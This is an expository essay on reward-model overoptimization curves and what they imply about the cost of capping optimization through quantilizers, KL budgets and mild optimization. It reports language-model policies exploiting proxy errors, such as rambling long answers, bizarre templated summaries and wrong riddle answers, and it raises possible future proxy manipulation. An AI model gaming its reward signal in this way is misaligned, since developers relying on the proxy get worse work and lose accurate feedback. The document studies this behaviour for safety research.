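# Reward overoptimization curves as evidence on the cost of capping optimization

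## Proxy rewards, limits on optimization, and the argument at issue

Reward overoptimization occurs when a machine learning system is optimized too hard against a learned measure of quality, so that past some point the measured score keeps rising while actual quality declines. This matters greatly for language models because developers commonly tune them against a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked the effect across reward models of many sizes and found a regular pattern in which true quality rises at first, peaks and then often falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

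That shape is relevant to an older proposal in AI safety to build systems that deliberately stop short of maximizing their objective. The obvious objection is that these systems would be less useful than ones that maximize fully. The loss of usefulness might be close to zero if the last stretch of optimization adds nothing to true quality or reduces it. This inference is attractive, but it rests on more assumptions than it first appears to.

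### From comparisons to a reward model

Few people could write down a formula for a good summary, but most can say which of two summaries they prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, turned that ability into a training signal. They took summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, asked hired labelers to choose the better of each pair, and gathered 64,832 comparisons. Then they gave a language model an extra output layer that produces one number per summary, and trained it so that the gap between two summaries' numbers would predict the labelers' choice. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the training loss is

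loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score the network assigns to an answer, and σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the first is preferred to the second. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The loss depends only on these differences, so adding ten to every score would not change it, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

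The score is only a proxy for what the labelers want. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity and to its training data, a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Some of the errors are systematic, because their reward models favored longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters gave the improved version the higher score only 62.6% of the time, whereas a separate group of human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A small bias like this hardly matters for ranking ordinary summaries, but it matters more when a model is trained to maximize the score. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

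A second gap separates the labels from what people really want, because labelers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Their own experiments leave out this gap. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large, fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. In work of this kind, "true quality" means the gold model's score, or gold reward.

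### Two ways of optimizing against it

Researchers call a language model a policy when they think of it as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The base policy is the model before optimization against the proxy.

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself does not change, and the strength of the optimization depends only on n. The drawback is that the model must generate n answers to produce one usable answer.

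Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The training algorithm has the policy write answers, treats the proxy score of each as a reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, so that training maximizes

(average proxy score) − β × KL(optimized policy ‖ base policy),

where KL is a measure of distance that the next section defines and β sets the strength of the penalty. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, with β at zero the objective contains no reference to the base policy at all. Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty for two reasons. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned its job.

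When β is positive, the problem has an exact solution, known as exponential tilting. It multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's proxy score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that the proxy score tilts the probabilities more steeply when β is smaller.

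### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the base policy gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Best-of-4 sampling draws four answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It returns A only if all four draws are A, which happens with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296. All four draws are A or B with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so it returns B with probability 0.6561 − 0.1296 = 0.5265. It returns C with the remaining probability, 0.3439.

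| Answer | Proxy score | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1296 | 0.216 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5265 | 1.755 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3439 | 3.439 |

The density ratio in the last column is an answer's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy. Optimization made C about three and a half times as likely.

KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, and usually just "KL") condenses the column into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the answers that the optimized policy gives:

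0.1296 × log 0.216 + 0.5265 × log 1.755 + 0.3439 × log 3.439 ≈ 0.52.

The KL is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. Two identical policies have a KL of zero. Gao and colleagues plot their curves against d, the square root of the KL, reasoning that KL behaves like a squared distance. In the example, d is about 0.72.

Chi-squared divergence is the average of the density ratio over the optimized policy's answers, minus one. For best-of-4 this gives 0.1296 × 0.216 + 0.5265 × 1.755 + 0.3439 × 3.439 − 1 ≈ 1.13. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio instead, which makes a large difference for rare answers. An answer that becomes a thousand times more likely enters the KL average as 6.9 and the chi-squared average as 1,000.

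Exponential tilting with β = 1 changes the probabilities of the same three answers to about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, at a KL of 0.30. Halving β puts about two thirds of the probability on C and raises the KL to 1.06.

Many papers calculate the KL for best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n and treat this formula as exact. It gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so KL grows very slowly with the number of samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound. In the three-answer example it gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.52. The gap can be much larger. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true KL when each answer is so improbable that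 n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice, which is usually the case for long free-form text but not for a yes-or-no question.

### How proxies fail under pressure

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it:

- Regressional: choosing for a high proxy score also chooses for whatever noise the score contains.
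- Extremal: optimization moves into a region where the familiar relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: acting on the proxy fails to move the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that these failures tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A proxy that works well under light optimization may therefore still fail under stronger optimization.

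Regressional failure alone does not necessarily reduce true quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then true quality still rises on average with the proxy score, though by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues observed a decline in true quality, which they attributed mainly to extremal failure, where the optimized answers had become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. They did not expect to see adversarial failure, because their models were not capable enough to produce it.

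### Mild optimization

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, uses "mild optimization" for the aim of designing systems that pursue a goal without trying harder than they have to. For example, a maximizer told to make 1,000 paperclips would make them and then use every resource it could get to become more certain that the count was right. Fixing the number of paperclips doesn't prevent this, because the machine can always make success slightly more probable. Taylor and colleagues remark that many existing systems are mild optimizers only because they lack the capability to be anything else, and that nobody can rely on this as systems improve. They add that it was not clear how to penalize "optimizing too hard", because it was not clear how to measure optimization.

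Limits appeal to designers because they do not require a list of the proxy's errors. A designer who could write such a list would fix the proxy instead. A limit requires only a pattern of behavior that is acceptable on the whole, such as the base policy's, and a rule for how far the system may depart from it. A cap is a fixed limit of this kind, such as a KL budget for reinforcement learning, a maximum n for best-of-n, or a quantile.

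An early idea was the satisficer, which Nick Bostrom suggested for AI, borrowing the term from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected result clears a threshold, even if it isn't the best plan. This works if the system considers easy plans first, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will, and it doesn't limit how extreme a plan can be. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and it may adopt that plan because it clears the threshold. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

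Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a way to limit the plan. The forum post *When to use quantilization* restates the definition, in which a q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and returns a random one from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks at random from the best 1%. *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests weighting the base distribution by how likely a human would be to take each action, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant compare the choice to taking an apple from a big heap with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely fine even though nobody has inspected each apple.

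In the three-answer example, B and C make up exactly the top 40% of the base policy. A 0.4-quantilizer therefore never gives A, and it gives B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, keeping their original proportions. Both have a density ratio of 2.5, which is 1/q, the highest ratio any action can have under a q-quantilizer. This limit implies Taylor's guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. In the example, the quantilizer's KL is 0.92, well above the 0.52 of best-of-4, but its largest density ratio is lower, at 2.5 compared with 3.44.

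Work on such designs continues under several names. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, for example, describes agents that receive constraints to fulfill and have no objective function to maximize. All these approaches give up some of the benefits of optimization. According to MIRI's announcement, agents that pick good strategies rather than the best ones reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable AI. Theory alone does not settle how much benefit is lost, and overoptimization curves look useful for answering that question.

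### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for thinking that the price is small runs as follows.

1. Against a fixed learned proxy, true quality peaks at a finite amount of optimization.
2. The curve is flat near its peak, so a cap that stops somewhat early costs little true quality.
3. Designers can locate the peak well enough to put a cap near it.
4. The quantity on the horizontal axis of the measured curves is the quantity that a mild optimizer limits.
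5. Future proxies will stay about as flawed as the ones in the experiments.
6. The errors and the stakes in real use resemble those in the experiments.

Conclusion: capping optimization forgoes little.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims different people hold for different reasons. Premise 1 comes from Gao and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern two years earlier with human labelers, who found that light optimization improved the summaries but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

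Premise 2, about how flat the peak is, mostly describes the fitted curves, since any smooth curve is flat close to its maximum. Beirami and colleagues show a related pattern of diminishing returns. They prove that a best-of-n answer beats an answer from the base policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for four samples and 99% for a hundred. They conclude that very good trade-offs between win rate and KL are available with n below 1,000. But they count wins by the score being optimized, so their result applies to the proxy and not to true quality.

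Gao and colleagues claim part of what premise 3 states about locating the peak. Their formulas predict the height of the peak for reward models of different sizes. They also chose a formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at values up to 60,000, where it held. Demski and Garrabrant describe a way to set a quantilizer's cap that doesn't need a peak. The designer estimates the proxy's average error over the base distribution, decides how much expected error is tolerable, and divides the first figure by the second to get the fraction q.

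Premise 4 comes from combining two literatures. Taylor and colleagues list early stopping, which means ending a training run before it converges, as an ad hoc form of mild optimization. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup a KL penalty affected true quality just as early stopping would, and they cite Taylor among proposals for reducing overoptimization. A reader of both may well conclude that a KL budget is mild optimization and that the curves show how much true quality is lost by using it, though neither work draws that conclusion.

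Advocates of mild optimization mostly argue from guarantees rather than from overoptimization curves. *When to use quantilization*, following an argument by V. Kosoy, holds that quantilizing gives the best lower bound on true value when the part of the designer's wishes missing from the utility function could be any loss at all. Such a guarantee is a reason to accept a cap even if it sacrifices a lot of value. The claim that the sacrifice is small is separate and has to be supported by the measured curves.

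Anyone who applies the curves to later systems tacitly assumes premises 5 and 6, but the researchers who measured the curves do not assert them. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating because their scaling laws may break down once models can manipulate the proxy. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and were concerned with settings where a single small mistake can be catastrophic.

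## How true quality rises, peaks and falls in measurements

Researchers have tested the existence of a peak more directly than the other five premises. The test is laborious because someone has to judge answers from many policies, each optimized to a different degree, and the differences between neighboring policies are small. The gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues, on models of the GPT-3 generation, is still the main source for the shape of the curve. There is less evidence from human judges and later models, but most of it agrees with that experiment.

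### The experiment with a gold model

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early line of instruction-following models. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so even the largest was half the size of the gold model.

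The base policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human-written demonstrations to follow a broad range of instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy using best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the answers with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

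### The fitted curves

Two short formulas fit the gold scores well. For best-of-n the formula is

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d).

R is the average gold reward, d is again the square root of the KL, and α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data for each method. The best-of-n formula multiplies out to α√KL − β·KL. The α term produces the initial rise, but the β term grows faster and eventually outweighs it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gold reward is 0.75 at 1 nat, 1.0 at 4 nats and back to zero at 16. The reinforcement learning formula with the same constants gives 1.0, 1.65 and 2.61 at the same KL values, because log d grows slowly. That curve also turns down, but at a much larger KL.

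Gao and colleagues connect α and β to different kinds of Goodhart failure. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, with a slope steeper than α, and they interpret the difference as regressional failure, or selection for noise. They attribute mostly to extremal failure the β term, which shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. For reinforcement learning, they could use a single α for every size of proxy. Since log 1 is zero, these fitted curves all have the same gold reward at 1 nat and differ only in how they bend away from that point. The formula can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite, but a variant without this defect extrapolated worse.

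Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying candidates on the data rather than deriving them from theory, so the formulas may merely describe the points they were chosen to fit. For best-of-n, the successful advance test at n = 60,000 is good evidence against this. But the formulas depend on d, and although the test used sixty times as many samples as the original data, it extended d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula had no such advance test. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the low-KL part of their data and compared the result with the rest, which is a weaker check because they had already seen the whole range when they chose the formula.

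OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, reports that in the settings its researchers had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL of about 10 nats before true quality started to fall. The researchers hoped to get much further with better reward models and better training. Gao and colleagues found that the KL at which true quality peaks varies with the size of the proxy.

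### What moves the peak and what does not

A developer can limit KL by stopping training early, or by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward and letting training settle. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in runs where the policy and the proxy both had 1.2 billion parameters, and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, but the gold reward there was no higher than in an unpenalized run at the same KL.

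At any given KL, the proxy score was higher in the penalized runs, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy score and gold reward. One commenter in the forum discussion of the paper by Gao and colleagues was shocked that the penalty looked just like early stopping on the gold curves but not at all like it on the proxy curves. A developer who could see only the proxy score would conclude that the penalty had helped.

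On this evidence, a KL penalty affects quality only by setting where optimization stops. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their runs without a penalty were also restrained, because PPO itself discourages large changes from one update to the next, which makes the distance from the base policy grow much more slowly. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they say they do not know why.

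Policy size mattered less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started out with better answers and gained less from optimization. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical, so the larger policy does not seem to have exploited the proxy's errors sooner. If this held in general, developers could find a KL cap on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. But two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, are limited evidence for a general rule.

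A KL cap chosen for one optimization method does not carry over to another. In best-of-n, KL divergence from the base policy grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning therefore uses far more KL for the same gain in gold reward, and it also reaches a far higher KL before the gold reward falls. A cap that stops reinforcement learning just before its peak would let best-of-n go well past its peak. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed the difference with human labelers, who found summaries from best-of-n and PPO policies with equal proxy scores about equally good, even though the PPO policy was further from the base policy.

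Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL, and the two methods look much more alike on that plot. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but peaks at a somewhat higher gold reward.

### What the gold model leaves out

The curves treat the gold model's score as true quality, so they can't show where that score departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. One of their examples illustrates it. It lists the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as n increased.

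| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer, the sponge, appeared at n = 10, and further optimization replaced it with wrong ones. But the gold model gave its highest score in the table to the pothole, the answer at n = 30,000, although few people would agree. A single riddle doesn't prove much, and Gao and colleagues point out that scores for individual questions vary far more than the averages. Averaging over many questions smooths out that variation, but it doesn't correct consistent errors in the gold model's scores.

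The proxies may also share some of the gold model's mistakes, since they too are GPT-3 networks and they learned from its labels. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. If both models score the same bad answer highly, it counts as a success in the measured curve. A person grading the same policies would probably see quality peak lower, and perhaps earlier.

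Even human labels don't fully capture true quality, because labelers can want something different from the people who hired them. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project in which labelers thought the model's summaries were good and the researchers thought they were fairly poor. A curve drawn from those labels would have shown an improvement. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

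### Curves from human judges

Those labelers' comparisons still show the clearest decline in human-judged quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of PPO policies with different KL penalties against an early reward model, which was trained on about three quarters of the data they eventually collected. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimization improved the summaries, but those from the most heavily optimized policy, at a KL of 250 nats, were bizarre. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued with swearing and pleas for help. Its summaries of unrelated posts followed the same template, often with the same misspelling.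 Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

Quality fell somewhere before 250 nats, and the drop is large enough to see without a statistical test. The rise was also substantial. With the final reward models and a sensible amount of optimization, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters beat the users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained without human feedback.

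Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n up to n = 2,048 against their reward models and against ROUGE, an older metric that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when summaries were selected by ROUGE. The rise and fall therefore also occurs with metrics other than neural reward models.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a framework for simulating human annotators with language models, contains a second set of human-judged curves. As optimization raised the proxy score, win rates judged by human annotators rose and then fell. The simulated annotators reproduced this pattern only when the researchers made their judgments more variable. When the simulation used GPT-4's preferences without that added variability, best-of-1024 came out much better than PPO, a result that strongly disagreed with the human data. The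 decline was strongest when the simulation combined random label errors with 13 different annotators, though label errors alone seemed to be enough to produce it. The researchers hypothesize that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, which is then overoptimized sooner.

If they are right, the gold-model curves may be too optimistic, because Gao and colleagues used labels with no noise. They had tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but stopped because the results were noisier. Their experiments show that true quality can decline even without label noise, but how much noise speeds up the decline in their setting is unknown.

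The most recent work with human ratings covers only the very beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and calculated how the average human rating changes when exponential tilting shifts weight toward items with high proxy scores. They generated no new text. For small amounts of tilting they proved that

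gain in human rating ≈ A√KL + B·KL.

This has the same shape as the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but here it follows from a calculation. Suppose the proxy scores have mean zero and standard deviation one, and tilting multiplies each item's weight by e^(s × score). For small s, the average human rating rises by about s times the covariance between rating and score, while the KL is about s²/2. Substituting √(2·KL) for s gives a gain proportional to the square root of KL. So any proxy that correlates positively with human ratings will produce an initial rise of this form. B depends partly on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are.

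Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each collection and predicted the gains on the remaining 70%. The two-term formula predicted the gains more accurately than the square-root term alone, although the B term typically made up only 1% to 13% of the predicted gain. They tested the formula up to a KL of 0.10 nats. Best-of-2, the mildest form of best-of-n, already has a KL of up to 0.19 nats, and OpenAI's rough figure for the peak is a hundred times the limit of their test. Choi and colleagues state that a negative B indicates shrinking gains and does not predict a downturn. Their result is good support for the low-KL end of the curve, but it adds no evidence on whether human ratings peak beyond that from Stiennon and colleagues and the *AlpacaFarm* experiments.

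They also trained a policy on a small scale, with a reward model as the judge. At an average KL of about 0.04 nats, it achieved about half the gain that ideal tilting would give at the same KL. It seems that real optimizers can waste much of their KL even when they are nowhere near the peak.

### Decline without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the decline depends on a separate reward model that reinforcement learning can exploit, by studying methods without one. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the same kind of loss as reward-model training, but replaces the score r with β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the base policy. Here β again sets how strongly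 the model is tied to the base policy. The language model learns directly from the comparisons, and its own probabilities serve as the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 judged how often the results beat the summaries in the dataset. Win rates again rose with KL and then fell. When the constraint keeping the model close to the base policy was weak, the best model often came after a quarter of a single pass through the data, and the rest of the training made it worse. They also saw this pattern with Gemma 2 2B on a dataset of conversations.

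These methods generate no new answers during training, so a policy can't search for answers that a fixed scorer overrates. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that quality falls because the comparisons leave too much undetermined. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the base policy gives A and B equal probability, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimizes the DPO loss. The loss is the same whether A and B get half the probability each or C, which no labeler ever saw, gets nearly all of it. With real text, almost every possible answer is missing from the comparisons, as C is here. In a toy problem small enough to track every possible sequence, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

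The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fits about equally well. The data support a hump but don't show which formula describes it, and the two formulas can diverge a good deal outside the measured range.

The effect of model size appears to differ from what Gao and colleagues found. Under the same settings, the model with 1 billion parameters reached much higher KL and its quality began to decline almost immediately, whereas the largest model was less prone to overoptimization. The two findings may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy and kept the proxy fixed, while in DPO the policy and the implicit reward are the same network, so both grow together. Anyone transferring a KL cap from a small model to a large one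 would therefore need to know which kind of training is involved.

### Newer models, and curves that do not fall

Practitioners now treat the pattern as routine. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* says that in training runs with human feedback, the training reward repeatedly keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Controlled measurements on recent models are scarcer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and prompts that included code and mathematics. They mainly studied how much gain a given number of comparisons can support. Their fitted law, which explains 97% to 99% of the variation, rises with the square root of KL and then levels off. It has no term for a decline, so it is better evidence that quality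 rises and then stops improving than that it later falls.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold ratings of a 4-billion-parameter policy for five sizes of reward model. Its KL values come from smoothed records that the researchers could only partly reconstruct, and they caution against treating the values as a validated KL budget. Neither study used human judges. The models in these controlled experiments are small, with policies of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so it is an extrapolation to claim that the most capable current systems would peak at a similar KL.

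Some curves never turn down within the range of the experiment. In the tests by Rafailov and colleagues, the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, deliberately produced both kinds of curve by writing proxies by hand. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO for up to 5,000 steps and used an open 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. Their crudest proxy was the number of words in the answer. Training on it raised the gold reward for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps. The gold reward then fell steadily while the length score kept rising.

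A penalty for repetition made the fall much smaller. Kim and Seo then added a measure of relevance to the question, and for questions with a definite answer they rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead of length. With this proxy, the gold reward rose throughout training.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that experiments will find a peak for every imperfect proxy. But a run without a decline is hard to interpret, because the peak may lie just beyond the last step. Kim and Seo note that an earlier study, which reported good results from rewarding length alone, trained for at most 400 steps. In Kim and Seo's own runs, the gold reward was still rising at that point.

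## What a cap forgoes, and whether the peak can be located

Where true quality does peak, the amount a cap gives up depends on how far short of the peak it stops and how fast quality was still rising there. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas simple enough to calculate this loss exactly. But to use them this way, a developer has to know roughly where the peak is, and the proxy score doesn't reveal that because it rises both before and after the peak.

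### How much of the gain a cap keeps

For best-of-n the gold reward is R = d(α − βd). Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d* = α / 2β,

where the gold reward is α²/4β. (In the caption to their plot of predicted maxima, Gao and colleagues give α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the gold reward is R = d(α − β log d). Its slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at

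log d* = α/β − 1,

where the gold reward is βd*. With the constants from the earlier example, α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats. Reinforcement learning peaks at d ≈ 20, or about 400 nats.

Now let x = d/d*, so that x = 0.5 means half the distance to the peak. Substituting xd* for d turns the best-of-n formula into (α²/4β)(2x − x²) and the reinforcement learning formula into βd* · x(1 − ln x). Dividing each by the height of its peak removes α and β altogether:

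- share of the peak gain kept, best-of-n: 1 − (1 − x)²
- share of the peak gain kept, reinforcement learning: x(1 − ln x)

| Distance, as a fraction of the peak's (x) | KL, as a fraction of the peak's | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

A cap at half the distance to the peak uses a quarter of the KL and keeps 75% of the gain with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning. Missing the peak by 10% of the distance loses only 1% of the gain with best-of-n and about 0.5% with reinforcement learning. Under these formulas, premise 2 is right.

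These estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues also tried a formula with one more constant, R = d(α − βd^γ), and found that the best fits had small values of γ. With this formula, the share of the gain kept is x(1 + (1 − x^γ)/γ). Setting γ = 1 gives the best-of-n result, and letting γ shrink to zero gives the reinforcement learning result. For any γ between zero and one, stopping at half the distance to the peak keeps between 75% and 85% of the gain. Larger values of γ describe a curve that climbs in nearly a straight line and then drops sharply. As γ grows, the share kept at half the distance falls toward 50%, and even a small overshoot loses much of the gain. Stopping early therefore gives up little only if quality levels off gradually before it declines.

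The reinforcement learning formula is unreliable for very tight caps because its slope at zero is infinite. For example, it predicts a third of the peak's gain at 1% of the peak's KL, which is probably too optimistic.

Suppose best-of-n peaks near n = 1,100, which is about 6 nats. Eleven samples use a quarter of that, 1.5 nats, and give three quarters of the gain. Getting the last quarter takes a hundred times as much computation. It is also hard to overshoot by much in this case. Even n = 60,000 would keep 92% of the peak gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 nats, or 70 billion samples. A poor proxy with an early peak is more dangerous. If the peak is at n = 11, a developer who draws 1,100 samples loses the whole gain.

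Overshooting the peak by a factor of two is worse than undershooting it by a factor of two, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is should set the cap below their best guess. Suppose the best guess for the peak of a best-of-n curve is a distance D, but the true peak is equally likely to be at D/2 or 2D, with the same initial slope α. A cap at D keeps none of the peak gain if the peak is at D/2 and 75% of it if the peak is at 2D. A cap at 0.8D gives the highest average gain and keeps 64% of the peak gain in either case.

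With reinforcement learning, the peak is harder to locate because its location d* depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β is 4.4 instead of 4, the peak moves from about 400 nats to about 900. The same error would move the best-of-n peak by only 21% in KL. But the reinforcement learning curve is also broader, so a developer who optimizes to 900 nats when the peak is at 400 still keeps about 90% of the gain.

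### Is a quarter of the gain a small loss?

Gold reward has no natural unit, so "three quarters of the gain" is hard to interpret on its own. One way to convert it into results is to use the formula for training reward models, in which a score difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If optimizing up to the peak raises the score by 1, a cap that keeps three quarters of the gain lowers that figure to 68%, which is a modest loss for a chatbot.

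In a task with many steps, the same cap can forgo a larger share of the improvement. Suppose the base policy gets each step right 95% of the time and the policy at the peak 99%. A cap that keeps three quarters of this improvement gives 98%. Over fifty steps that must all succeed, the chance of finishing is 8% for the base policy, 36% with the cap and 61% at the peak, so the cap keeps only 54% of the gain on the whole task.

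An average curve also doesn't show how the loss from a cap is distributed across prompts. The curve could look the same whether the cap makes every answer slightly worse or leaves most answers unchanged and makes the system fail on a quarter of the prompts, perhaps the hard ones people wanted it for.

Prompts can also peak at different distances. Suppose half of them peak at D/2 and half at 2D, again with the same initial slope. Their average is an ordinary best-of-n curve that peaks at 0.8D. A cap at 0.8D achieves only 64% of what a separate cap for each prompt would achieve, but the average curve does not reveal this loss. The curves that Gao and colleagues published are averages over many prompts, so they do not rule out such a loss.

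### Finding the peak with a second judge

The proxy score does not show where true quality peaks, so a developer needs some measurement of true quality. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted the proxy score well.

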